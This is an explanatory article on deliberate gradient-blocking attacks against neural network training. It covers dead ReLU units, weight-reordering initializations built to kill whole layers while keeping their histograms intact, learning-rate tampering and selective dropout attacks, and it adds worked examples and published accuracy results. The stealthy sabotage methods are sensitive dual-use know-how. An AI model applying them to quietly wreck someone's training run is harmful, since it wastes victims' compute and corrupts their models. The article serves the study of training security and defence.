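# Deliberate gradient-blocking attacks on neural network training

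## How gradients teach a network and what can block them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs useful. Nearly all training relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of error, changes when that weight changes. Training software computes this list and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its number is zero. The software repeats this process, often millions of times.

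Gradient blocking is any deliberate manipulation that makes the useful gradients zero or ineffective. An attacker can do this through the initial weights, the settings or hardware of a training run, or the training data. Most of these attacks are availability attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to learn badly or slowly, rather than to make one specific error as in a backdoor attack. Most of the direct evidence comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits or thumbnail photographs, and it may not carry over to large language models.

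### From input to weight update

A network with one hidden layer and one output layer is enough to show the mechanism. Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by its incoming weights w and adds a bias b to get its pre-activation z. It then applies an activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer multiplies each unit's result a by an outgoing weight v, then adds up these products and a final bias c to get the prediction p.

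z = w · x + b

a = max(0, z)

p = (sum of v · a over the hidden units) + c

This calculation is the forward pass. The loss compares p with the correct answer y, for instance as L = ½(p − y)².

Backpropagation then works from the loss back towards the input. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the rate of change of a nested function is the product of the rates of change of its parts. For one training example and one hidden unit the gradients are:

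∂L/∂c = (p − y)

∂L/∂v = (p − y) · a

∂L/∂b = (p − y) · v · s

∂L/∂w = (p − y) · v · s · x

The factor s is the slope of ReLU at z. It equals 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so any product that includes s is zero when z is negative. In practice, the software averages each parameter's gradient over a batch of examples, multiplies it by the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameter.

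Suppose a network with two hidden ReLU units receives x = 1 and should output 3. Unit A has incoming weight 0.5, bias 0 and outgoing weight 2. Unit B has incoming weight −1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3. The final bias is 0. A's pre-activation is 0.5, so A adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the output. B's pre-activation is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so B adds nothing. The prediction is 1, and the error (prediction minus target) is −2. In the backward pass, the gradient is −2 for the final bias, −1 for A's outgoing weight, −4 for both A's incoming weight and A's bias, and 0 for all three of B's parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the prediction from 1 to 2.93 but leaves B unchanged.

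This is a problem only if no training input switches the unit on. With the input x = −1, B would have a pre-activation of 1 and an ordinary gradient, and ReLU networks are useful in large part because their units switch on for some inputs and off for others.

### Four ways to lose a gradient

A dead unit is a ReLU unit whose pre-activation is negative on every training input. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) describes this geometrically. The inputs that switch a unit off fill one side of a flat boundary, and the unit is dead when all the data lie on that side. Its incoming weights and bias get no gradient because the ReLU's slope, s, is 0, and its outgoing weight gets none because the unit's output, a, is 0.

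One dead unit only reduces the network's capacity, so a layer of a hundred units with one dead trains like a layer of ninety-nine. This reduction matters only when the network has no units to spare. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, trained small networks to reproduce the function |x|, which needs exactly two ReLU units, one for each arm of the V. All five of their runs succeeded with ten hidden units, but only one run in five succeeded with two. They calculate that a two-unit network has a probability above 0.43 of starting with too few live units.

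A dead layer is far worse than a dead unit, because that layer and all the layers before it stop learning. The chain rule multiplies in one slope for every layer between a weight and the loss, and when every unit in a layer is dead, that layer's slope is zero on every path back. This applies to a plain stack of layers; some designs add skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In the two-layer network above, only the final bias c can still learn, since its gradient, p − y, contains neither a nor s. In a deeper network, the layers after the dead one may still change, but they receive only zeros, whatever the input. If their biases also start at zero, as is common, they pass zeros on to the final layer, and again only the final bias changes.

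The network then gives the same output for every input. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dying ReLU and Initialization* that this holds for any loss and any gradient-based optimizer, and that training only finds the best constant, which is the mean of the targets under squared error and the median under absolute error. They also trained a ten-layer network with two units per layer to fit |x| a thousand times, each time from a standard random initialization. The network ended up constant in 93.6% of the runs and recovered the function in 2.2%. An image classifier that gave the same output for every image would score about 10% on ten equally common classes.

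Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing while every unit is live, a problem called the vanishing gradient that troubled networks built on older activation functions. The slope of the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is always positive but never exceeds 1/4, as *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) derives. Ten such layers multiply the gradient by at most (1/4)^10, about one millionth, unless large weights make up for it. The early layers still learn, but very slowly. A higher learning rate or longer training can help them, but neither helps a dead layer, because zero times any learning rate is zero. The remedies differ enough to treat the two problems separately, although Lu and his co-authors class dying ReLU units as a kind of vanishing gradient.

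Gradients can cancel even when no slopes are small. The software averages gradients over many examples, and large contributions with opposite signs can add up to zero. Suppose two examples have targets 0 and 2, and the network outputs 1 for both. The errors are +1 and −1, so each example alone would move the final bias, but their gradients for it cancel. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) provides a case that arises without an attack: once a collapsed network outputs the mean of its targets, the total gradient under squared error is zero for every parameter, including the final bias. A well-trained network at a good minimum also has a total gradient near zero, so telling it apart from a stuck network requires the loss or the gradients of single examples.

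### When a dead unit can come back

Whether a dead unit can recover depends on which layer it is in. In the first hidden layer, the unit's weights get no gradient, and its inputs are the training data, which do not change. Shin and Karniadakis show that such a unit never revives under gradient-based training.

Deeper in the network, a unit's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which change as the earlier layers learn. Suppose a unit has incoming weights 1 and −2 and bias −0.5. If its inputs are 0.2 and 0.5, its pre-activation is −1.3. If training later changes the inputs to 2 and 0.3, the pre-activation becomes 0.9 and the unit is live again, even though its own weights have not changed. This can happen only if the earlier layers are still learning, so every layer needs at least one live unit that the gradient can pass through.

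Whether a dead unit can recover also depends on its own weights. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias are zero or below, no change upstream can activate it. Shin and Karniadakis call such a unit permanently dead and the recoverable kind tentatively dead. The difference matters to an attacker because scattered dead units in the later layers may recover as training continues, whereas a fully dead layer cannot recover through gradient steps, however long the victim trains.

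### Units that die by accident

This can also happen without an attack. Training software usually draws the initial weights at random from a distribution centred on zero, and an unlucky draw can leave a whole layer negative. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes this as a common problem with random initialization, including the popular Kaiming (or He) and Xavier schemes in the PyTorch software library.

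Lu and his co-authors proved that as the number of layers in a fully connected ReLU network grows, the probability that the network is dead before training starts approaches one. The theorem assumes that every hidden layer has the same fixed number of units and that the weights and biases are drawn independently at random. It also requires that, for every unit in every layer, the chance that its bias and all its incoming weights are negative stays above some fixed positive number. Any distribution symmetric around zero satisfies this last condition, and a companion result covers the usual practice of setting all biases to zero.

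Rister and Rubin give a short argument for why a network with enough layers will almost certainly die. After the first layer, all inputs to a layer are zero or positive. If every weight and bias in the layer is negative, every pre-activation is negative and the layer is dead, whatever the data. When weights and biases are drawn symmetrically around zero, this has probability 2^−(N² + N) for a layer with N inputs and N units, or 1 in 64 when N is two. The probability is the same at every layer, so with enough layers this is almost certain to happen in at least one. Real networks die at shallower depths than this argument requires, because a layer with weights of both signs can also be dead.

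"Enough layers" carries most of the weight in that theorem. For any single input, each unit is off with probability one half, so all N units of a layer are off together with probability 2^−N. A network is alive if even one input gets through. The probability that a network of L layers starts dead is therefore at most

1 − (1 − 2^−N)^(L − 1)

For ten layers, this ceiling is about 92% at width 2 and below 1% at width 10. Simulations by Lu and colleagues are consistent with it. At ten layers, roughly 60% of their networks were born dead at width 3, more than 10% at width 5 and fewer than 1% at width 10. By their design rule, a width of log₂(L/δ) keeps the risk of a network with L layers being born dead below δ, so fourteen units per layer keep the risk for a hundred-layer network under 1%. Rister and Rubin similarly found that a network can be made arbitrarily deep provided it also grows wider.

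For a network with fifty layers of a hundred units each, the same bound puts the chance of accidental death at initialization at no more than about 4 in 10^29. If a plain network of that shape is dead before its first update, and its weights were supposed to come from an ordinary symmetric distribution, a bug or sabotage is a far more plausible explanation than bad luck.

Individual units can also die during training. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In layers without skip connections, units were generally active less than half the time by the end of training, and activity tended to fall from the input side to the output side. In their analysis of a single unit, they found that dying units can converge slowly regardless of the initial weights. *The effect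 of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) connects the problem to the scale of the target values and cites earlier work in which small rewards in reinforcement learning raised the risk. In the |x| experiment, 5.6% of the runs started with a live network and still ended as a flat line. Finding some dead units in a trained network is therefore normal, so an attacker who kills a moderate number of them has an innocent explanation.

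### Who could do it, and what for

The attacker's position determines which of these failures they can cause. A supplier of software libraries can tamper with the code that sets the initial weights. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) studies this attacker, who only permutes the weights the library has drawn and needs no training data. The attacker wants to lower accuracy or lengthen training without the victim noticing.

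*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) considers tampering with dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step. A supplier who ships a corrupted dropout routine may not see the labels of the training examples. A rogue employee of the cloud company, or the company itself, can read them and can therefore make the model fail on one chosen class while looking fine overall. The cloud company also has a commercial motive, since slower training means a larger bill. The paper mentions a startup that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019 over its model's degraded performance.

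*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines training data and distinguishes an insider who can reorder the examples from a contributor who can only add some. It assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, loss function and weights, and who also has access to the training data.

Federated learning servers and publishers of model weights may block gradients for other reasons. In federated learning, a server sends a model to many clients, who return updates computed on their own data. A protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of these updates. A dishonest server can get around this by sending a model with a dead layer to all clients but one, so that the sum exposes the remaining client's update. The publisher of a model's weights is often a defender who wants to stop others from retraining the model for harmful purposes.

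| Who | Controls | Must know | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library supplier | Code that sets initial weights or runs dropout | Shapes of the layers; no training data or labels | Failure or delay |
| Insider | Order and preparation of the data, sometimes the dropout code | Model, loss and data to choose a harmful order; labels to hit one class | Failure, delay or a blind spot |
| Cloud training provider | Machines and software that run the training | Little beyond the code, data and labels the customer uploads | Delay, failure or a blind spot |
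| Data contributor | Some labelled examples, but neither their order nor the weights | Model, loss and training data, in the attack of Li and colleagues | Failure or delay |
| Federated server | Weights sent to each client | Architecture, which it normally sets; no client data | Private data |
| Publisher of weights | The released weights | Likely methods and data of later retraining | Failure or delay of other people's retraining |

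"Failure" in the table ranges from losing a few points of accuracy to learning nothing. Some attackers can get the knowledge they need more easily than others. An insider or a cloud provider has white-box access through their work. Someone who adds images to a public dataset will rarely know which architecture will be trained on them, and is even less likely to have the rest of the training set. It is still unknown how well the data contributor's attack would work without that information.

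## Rearranging the initial weights so that units start dead

Whoever supplies the code that draws a network's initial weights can kill a whole layer by rearranging its weights, without changing their values. Grosse, Trost and colleagues first described this attack in *Adversarial Initialization* (2019). They later expanded the work into the longer paper introduced above, and published a conference version, *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The attacker they imagine is a company that tries to delay a competitor's product by getting a doctored library onto the competitor's machines.

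Reordering a weight matrix is harder to notice than cruder attacks because it preserves the matrix's mean, variance and entire histogram, although it greatly changes the average of each row. A careful victim would notice if the attacker scaled all the weights, which changes their variance, or built smaller layers than requested, which anyone inspecting the model would see.

### Sorting one matrix and crossing the next

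The attack works on two consecutive layers with weight matrices W1 and W2:

y = ReLU(W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2)

Each row of W1 holds the incoming weights of one first-layer unit, and each row of W2 holds those of one second-layer unit. Each column of W2 therefore holds the weights that the second layer applies to the output of one first-layer unit. The inputs x are zero or positive, as pixel values are when the victim scales them to between 0 and 1.

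The attacker sorts the values in W1 and puts the smaller half into the upper rows and the larger half into the lower rows, in random order within each half. Because the library draws weights around zero, the smaller half is almost entirely negative. The upper units therefore have negative pre-activations and output zero, while the lower units output large positive numbers.

The attacker then sorts W2 too, but fills it by columns. The larger, positive half goes into the left columns, where it multiplies the zeros from the dead upper units, and the negative half goes into the right columns, where it multiplies the large outputs of the live lower units. Each second-layer unit therefore sums only zeros and negative numbers, so its total is negative and the whole layer is dead.

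Two layers of two units each, with all biases at zero, are enough to check this by hand.

| Incoming weights of | As drawn | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, upper unit | 0.5, −0.2 | −0.2, −0.3 |
| First layer, lower unit | −0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Second layer, upper unit | 0.6, −0.4 | 0.6, −0.4 |
| Second layer, lower unit | −0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.1 |

With the weights as drawn, the input (1, 1) gives first-layer outputs of 0.3 and 0.1 and second-layer outputs of 0.14 and 0.02, so all four units are live. After reordering, the upper first-layer unit has a pre-activation of −0.5 and outputs 0, and the lower one outputs 0.9. The second layer's pre-activations are −0.4 × 0.9 = −0.36 and −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09, so both of its units output 0. The signs are the same for every input without negative entries. Reordering leaves the mean of W1 at 0.1 and the mean of W2 at 0.15.

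As with any dead layer, only the final bias can still learn. The lower first-layer unit is live and has a large output, but no gradient reaches it.

In an example this small, a modest bias can revive a dead unit. If every unit has a bias of 0.1 and the input is (0.5, 0.5), the last unit's pre-activation becomes −0.1 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.045, which is positive, so the unit is live again. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, the negative sum is far too large for a bias of 0.1 to offset.

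An arrangement like this could in principle come up by luck. For a matrix with N entries, of which a fraction r are "small", Grosse and colleagues give the probability as

(rN)! · ((1 − r)N)! / N!

With an even split, the odds are 1 in 6 for a two-by-two matrix and 1 in 12,870 for a four-by-four matrix. For the first matrix of the handwritten-digit network, which has 784 × 392 entries, the odds are worse than 1 in 10^92,000.

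### How far below zero the units land

Grosse and colleagues also derived how likely a unit is to be off. Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The small block then contains everything below a cut-off c, chosen so that a fraction r of the distribution lies below it. Writing φ for the height of the standard bell curve, the averages of the two blocks are

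mean of small block = −σ · φ(c/σ) / r

mean of large block = +σ · φ(c/σ) / (1 − r)

For an even split, the cut-off is zero and φ(0) is about 0.399, so the block of smaller weights averages −0.80σ and the block of larger weights averages +0.80σ. The variance within each block falls to about 0.36σ² because each contains only half of the normal distribution.

Now take a unit whose n incoming weights have mean μ and variance τ², and let the inputs be independent with mean m and variance v. Its pre-activation z has

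expected value of z = n · m · μ + bias

variance of z = n · (μ²v + τ²v + τ²m²)

A sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, so the probability that the unit is off is the area below zero under a normal curve with this mean and variance.

For 784 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean m is 1/2 and the variance v is 1/12. With zero bias, a unit in the small block has an expected pre-activation of 784 × ½ × (−0.80σ), or about −313σ. The variance of the pre-activation is about 137σ² and its standard deviation is 11.7σ, so the expected value lies about 27 standard deviations below zero. σ cancels when the expected value is divided by the standard deviation, so the scale of the initial weights doesn't matter when the bias is zero. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and for a network with 14 inputs it is only 3.6.

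The figure of 27 depends on treating the pixels as independent, but in real images neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, and some whole images are brighter than others. Since all the weights in the row have the same sign, these shared variations add up instead of cancelling. In the extreme case, where all 784 pixels of an image have the same brightness, the standard deviation rises to about 181σ and the expected value lies only 1.7 standard deviations below zero. Under a normal distribution, the unit would then switch on for about 4% of images.

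With an even split and zero bias, the unit never switches on, because negative weights times non-negative pixels cannot add up to a positive number. This argument is stronger than the statistical one and requires only that no pixel is negative. The statistics are useful when signs alone don't settle the matter, for instance when the bias is positive. In their 2019 experiments, Grosse and colleagues set the biases of fully connected layers to 0.1. With the usual He initialization, σ is about 0.05 for 784 inputs, and the small block averages about −0.04. A bias of 0.1 then switches the unit on only if the image's total brightness is below that of two or three fully white pixels, and any legible digit is brighter than that.

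Centring the pixels around zero, which is also common practice, does undermine the first step. The average input m is then zero, so the expected pre-activation is also zero and the unit is active about half the time. The attack would have to take effect deeper in the network, where the inputs are ReLU outputs and cannot be negative.

Grosse and colleagues leave out the corresponding calculation for the second layer because it is long and adds little. A rough estimate shows how little it adds. In their digit network, with evenly spread random inputs, the 196 live first-layer units each output about 16. The negative half of W2 averages about −0.057, so a second-layer unit has a pre-activation of around −176.

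### Leaving a few units alive

A network that learns nothing makes its owner suspicious, so the attacker would prefer one that learns badly. Grosse and colleagues therefore tried two weaker versions of the attack.

The soft knockout shrinks the small block. With r = 0.2, only a fifth of the first-layer units are dead. Three quarters of the live units now connect through W2's large block, whose weights average +0.35σ, and one quarter connect through the small block, whose weights average −1.40σ. The overall average is still negative, but close enough to zero that some second-layer units can end up above zero by chance.

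In their experiments, the attack's effect was nearly all or nothing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, networks did no better than random guessing when r was above 0.3. When r was 0.2 or less, they reached normal accuracy but needed more epochs, according to Grosse's (2020) dissertation *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, which includes the attack. At r = 0.25, networks either failed completely or trained more slowly.

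The formulas above suggest why the threshold is so sharp. If all live first-layer outputs are treated as equal, a second-layer unit in these networks lies about 3.7 standard deviations below zero at r = 0.25 but only 2.2 at r = 0.2. With 49 units in the layer, the chance that at least one starts live rises from under 1% to about 50%. Real images light up different pixels, which gives the units more chances to start live than this estimate assumes. Once one unit is live, the first layer can learn, and the other second-layer units can recover too because they have positive weights on many live inputs.

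The shift attack gives the attacker finer control over how many units stay active. The attacker splits each matrix by sign, arranges the halves as in the full attack, and then slides one matrix by k positions so that the blocks no longer line up exactly. In a fully connected network, Grosse and colleagues equate k with the number of units that stay active. With a small k, the victim trains a layer of hundreds of units in which only a handful are active.

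The published instructions for reproducing this attack are incomplete. The 2019 version slides the columns of the second matrix, the pseudocode in the longer paper slides the rows of the first, and neither explains how to reshape the matrices. Taken literally, the instructions for a slide of four positions would pair positive weights with only 4 of the 196 live first-layer units, too few to lift any second-layer unit above zero. The networks in the experiments did learn, so the code presumably did something that the pseudocode leaves out.

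### What the attacks did to accuracy

For each setting, Grosse and colleagues trained 50 tampered networks from different random seeds and compared them with 50 untampered networks from the same seeds. The fully connected networks had hidden layers of 392 and 49 units and trained for 300 epochs on Fashion-MNIST or on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, for 200 epochs. They recorded each network's best test accuracy during training, so a victim could not have got a higher accuracy by stopping at a different epoch.

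| Attack | Network and data | Setting | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fully connected, MNIST | | Over 98% |
| None | Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | | Over 90% |
| None | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | | About 65% |
| Soft knockout | Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | r above 0.3 | 10%, the level of guessing |
| Soft knockout | Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | r = 0.2 | Normal for most seeds, but later |
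| Soft knockout | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | r = 0.2 and 0.5 in alternate layers | Under 50% |
| Shift | Fully connected, both datasets | k = 4 or 8 | Around 50% at most |
| Shift | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | k = 8, one filter | About 43% on average |
| Shift | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | k = 8, sixteen filters | About 50% on average |
| Shift | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | k = 4 | Most networks fail |

On Fashion-MNIST, the shift attack also lengthened training by around 50 epochs. On MNIST, its effect on training time was less clear, because several networks did no better than random guessing and reached their best result in the first epoch.

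The attacker must choose the shift from a narrow range. Ten active units were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST and twelve on Fashion-MNIST, so a shift that leaves slightly too many units active does nothing, while one that leaves too few makes the network useless and reveals the attack. The right shift depends on how hard the task is, which the attacker doesn't know. Grosse and colleagues suggest guessing from the size of the layers, since people build larger networks for harder problems. A victim who responds by enlarging the network may eventually succeed, but will still have lost time and computing power.

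In the 2019 version, Grosse and colleagues mention that some untampered networks reached only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where ordinary training should do far better. They took this as a hint that stealthier attacks may exist. These weak baselines also make the size of the attack's effect somewhat less certain, although accuracies of around 50% across most seeds are hard to explain by a few bad baselines.

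### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides filters, which are sets of small weight grids, across an image. Each filter has one grid per input channel and produces one output channel. The attack treats filters as it treats rows in a fully connected layer. It puts the small weights in half of the first layer's filters, which makes half of that layer's output channels inactive. In every filter of the next layer, it puts the negative weights in the grids for active channels and the positive weights in the grids for inactive ones, so that layer's outputs are all likely to be zero.

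The attacker can soften this by choosing how far to shift a filter's channels and how many filters to shift. The fully connected networks either succumbed to the soft knockout or recovered from it, but LeNet reached an intermediate accuracy. The attacked LeNets typically had their best result near the beginning of training and then got worse, and most of the shifted ones peaked earlier than untampered LeNets. This is a poor result for an attacker who wants to waste the victim's time, since a victim who watches the test accuracy would stop early.

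### Small networks and sigmoid networks

Reordering works badly on very small networks, where each sum has too few terms to be reliably negative. Grosse and colleagues tested this on two small tasks, judging credit applications from 14 features and recognizing spam from 56. Even at r = 0.45, close to a full knockout, the soft version had little effect on accuracy, though it lengthened training on average.

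For such networks, the attack replaces sorting with an off-the-shelf optimizer, which searches for weights that minimize the network's summed outputs while keeping the sum of squared weights in each matrix fixed. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data, because a batch of uniform random noise works reasonably well instead, and freshly drawn random matrices can stand in for the later layers. The search took less than a second. The attacked networks either failed completely or reached their original accuracy later than usual, so this version is hard to use discreetly. The altered weights are also less well disguised, because fixing the sum of their squares does not fix their mean.

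Logistic sigmoid units cannot die, so Grosse and colleagues tried to make their gradients vanish instead. They gave almost all entries of each weight matrix the same small value and put a few large ones in a single line of the matrix to restore the original mean and variance. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the weights as it moves towards the input, so tiny weights shrink it at every layer, and the sigmoid's small slope shrinks it further. On MNIST the best accuracy stayed just below 70%. On the credit task it fell only slightly, to about 90%, but training took up to 2,000 epochs instead of roughly 1,200. The same weights also lowered the accuracy of a ReLU network on MNIST. A histogram of the weights would immediately expose this attack, because nearly all of them fall in one spike.

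### Other optimizers, initializers and learning rates

A victim with a disappointing network will usually try other settings before suspecting the library. Grosse and colleagues tested three such changes.

Repeating the shift attack with Glorot (also called Xavier) initialization instead of He initialization made a negligible difference to vulnerability. This is expected, since both schemes draw weights symmetrically around zero and differ mainly in scale. He initialization gave better accuracy both with and without the attack.

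They compared two optimizers, plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Adam converged earlier and reached higher accuracy in both attacked and clean networks. They ran this comparison only with the optimization-based attack on the two small tasks. For the shift attack, they argued instead that no optimizer can use a gradient of zero, and that any difference between optimizers comes from how well they train the remaining units. The argument is sound for dead units, but it doesn't establish how much a better optimizer could improve the training of the live ones.

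The third change was the learning rate. For MNIST networks with k = 4, the team tried 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0005 besides the default of 0.001. Higher rates raised the best accuracy from about 40% to 55%, but more networks failed completely. The lower rate made training converge faster without improving the result. A clean network can reach 99%, so tuning the learning rate is not a remedy. A victim could easily mistake the 15-point gain for progress towards a fix, and the team's survey of programmers' question-and-answer sites suggests that few people would think to check the initial weights.

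### Do the results carry over to modern networks?

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a modern network. Grosse and colleagues used only plain fully connected networks and LeNet, without normalization layers or skip connections, both of which should weaken the attack. Skip connections bypass a dead layer, and batch normalization subtracts each unit's average pre-activation over a batch, so a unit can't easily stay negative on every example.

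Later papers have cited or borrowed the attack without settling this question. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, list tampering with initial weights in a survey of attacks on the randomness used in machine learning, but rely on the original results. Li and colleagues used the soft knockout to make poisoned training data, again for a fully connected network on MNIST. *(A)iSpy* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about skip connections. It describes a different sabotage method, which adds noise to some layers late in training and lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 0.10 to 2.88 percentage points. The drops were smaller in ResNets, which have skip connections, and the paper attributes this to cleaner gradients passing around the noisy layers.

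The closest test of harmful initial weights on larger networks used a different mechanism, in which gradients flowed normally. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on randomly labelled images, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for normal training. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did much worse on new images than they did from ordinary initial weights. Under plain gradient descent, a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.8% to 56.0%. An attacker using this method would need the victim's images, though not their labels, and would have to train a whole network in advance.

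Ordinary training techniques largely undid the damage. With data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the same ResNet-18 reached 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from a random one. Most of these techniques would not help a dead layer. Cropped and flipped images still have no negative pixels, and momentum, which Liu and colleagues also found helpful, only accumulates past gradients, which are zero here. Weight decay could help because it shrinks every weight a little at each step, even when the loss gradient is zero. If the units have positive biases, the negative sums might eventually shrink enough for some units to switch on again. Grosse and colleagues report no experiment with weight decay, so it is unclear whether this would happen in a normal training run.

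## Tampering with the learning rate, dropout and hardware during training

Even if a network starts with sound weights, one oversized update can kill a live unit. Suppose a ReLU unit with weight w = 1 and bias b = 0 is trained on one example with input 1, target t = 0 and loss ½(y − t)², where y is the unit's output. The output is 1, so the error is 1 and the gradient is 1 for both w and b.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives w = 0.9 and b = −0.1. The unit is still live and now outputs 0.8 for the same input, which is closer to the target. With a learning rate of 3, the update gives w = −2 and b = −3. The pre-activation is then −2x − 3, which lies between −3 and −5 for every input x from 0 to 1, so the unit is dead throughout that range.

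A learning rate of η moves the pre-activation at x = 1 to 1 − 2η. A rate of 0.5 hits the target exactly, and anything higher overshoots it. After an overshoot, the next gradient for a unit without ReLU would point the other way, but ReLU has zero slope below zero, so no correction follows. The problem doesn't show in the loss, which falls from 0.5 to 0 because the dead unit happens to output the target.

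### Raising the learning rate on single units

Someone who controls the training settings could block gradients on purpose, but the closest experiments come from a thesis on making networks smaller. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) looked for useless units to remove, and raised the learning rate on single units to produce some. Evci calls this an attack, but the study is diagnostic and involves no adversary.

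Evci trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. On ten steps, usually ten steps apart, Evci made the rate many times higher for one unit's incoming weights, but not for its bias. To measure how much the unit mattered, Evci replaced its output with its average over 1,000 validation images and recorded the change in the loss. Evci counts a unit as dead when this change is close to zero, so a unit can be dead even if its pre-activation is sometimes positive, for instance because the next layer doesn't use its output.

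In a plain ReLU network, most units became more important. Their weights and outputs grew, and larger outputs mean larger gradients for the outgoing weights. Two of the four units in the second layer responded differently, and at least one of them died, with all its pre-activations shifted below zero.

The worked example suggests why the results varied. With a target of 3 instead of 0, the error would be −2, and the same learning rate of 3 would give w = 7 and b = 6, making the unit active on every input from 0 to 1. A larger learning rate only moves the parameters further in the direction set by the current gradient, so an attacker who controls only the step size can't be sure of killing a particular unit.

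Batch normalization did not reliably protect the units. A higher learning rate made a unit's weights and largest outputs grow, which raised the variance of its pre-activations. Batch normalization divides the pre-activations by their standard deviation, so it squeezed the unit's other values together and shrank the gradient flowing back through the unit. Some units lost most of their importance this way, while others recovered. Larger learning rate multipliers did more damage, but the timing of the attack had no consistent effect. In networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that is flat at both ends, a multiplier of 1,000 pushed the outputs of all four units tested towards the flat ends, where the gradient vanishes.

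None of this harmed the network as a whole. The plain ReLU networks reached about 61% accuracy with or without the attack, and with batch normalization the loss curves didn't change even when a unit became useless. This makes the manipulation hard to notice but pointless on this small scale. To harm the network, an attacker would have to kill many units at once, which Evci did not try.

### Settings that a victim would check

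Slowing the training of a whole network is easier than disabling selected units. Grosse and colleagues tested such a slowdown in an appendix by setting the learning rate to 10^−6 instead of the usual 10^−3, which leaves the gradients intact but shrinks the weight updates. On the credit and MNIST tasks, training took longer and accuracy fell. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so a first-layer weight in their digit network would need about 50,000 steps to move by 0.05, one standard deviation of its initial value, compared with about 50 at the usual rate.

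They also drew the initial weights with the wrong variance, dividing 2 by the number of units in a layer instead of the number of its inputs. Training took longer, and more networks failed to converge on the credit task, but accuracy on the spam task did not change. The change in variance was mild, because the first layer of the credit network has 14 inputs and 7 units, which only doubles the variance of its weights.

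In their third test, Grosse and colleagues used what they call a very large dropout probability, with rates of 0.005 for spam and 0.01 for MNIST. These are almost certainly the probabilities of keeping a unit, although the paper doesn't say so. If they were the probabilities of dropping one, each of the spam network's 28-unit hidden layers would lose a unit on only about one example in seven, which could hardly cause the slower training and lower accuracy they report. If they are the probabilities of keeping a unit, and the dropout applied to the hidden layers, a 28-unit layer would lose all its units on about 87% of the spam examples, and the digit network's 49-unit layer would lose all its units on about 61% of the MNIST examples.

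Grosse and colleagues considered changes to the learning rate or dropout rate too easy to notice, since developers routinely adjust both. A victim might also switch dropout off.

### Choosing which units dropout removes

Yuan and colleagues attack dropout by choosing which units to drop. Normal dropout with rate r sets each unit to zero with probability r and multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − r) to compensate. Their attacker keeps the rate and the scaling, so an auditor who compares the layer's inputs with its outputs will find the right share of zeros and correct values everywhere else. Even if the auditor notices a pattern in the zeros, the attacker can say it arose by chance.

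A dropped unit learns nothing from the current example. If m is the dropout factor, which is 0 for a dropped unit and 1/(1 − r) for a kept one, the gradients from the two-layer network become

∂L/∂v = (p − y) · m · a

∂L/∂w = (p − y) · v · m · s · x

Both are zero when m is zero. Ordinary dropout drops different units each time, so every unit receives gradients over many steps, but an attacker can prevent the most useful units from ever receiving them.

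The attacker has to choose cleverly which units to drop. Yuan and colleagues first tried dropping every unit for the first half of the images in every batch. This wasted half the data, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%.

Their *min activation* attack does far more damage. The attacker sorts a batch's activations entering the dropout layer and drops the largest ones. The team tested this on the last dropout layer of three networks, at the common rate of 0.5, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three datasets, contains small photographs in a hundred classes.

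| Dataset | Network | Epochs | Accuracy with normal dropout | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Four fully connected layers | 5 | 97.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 12 | 82.8% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Modified VGG-16 | 20 | 60.9% | 1.0% |

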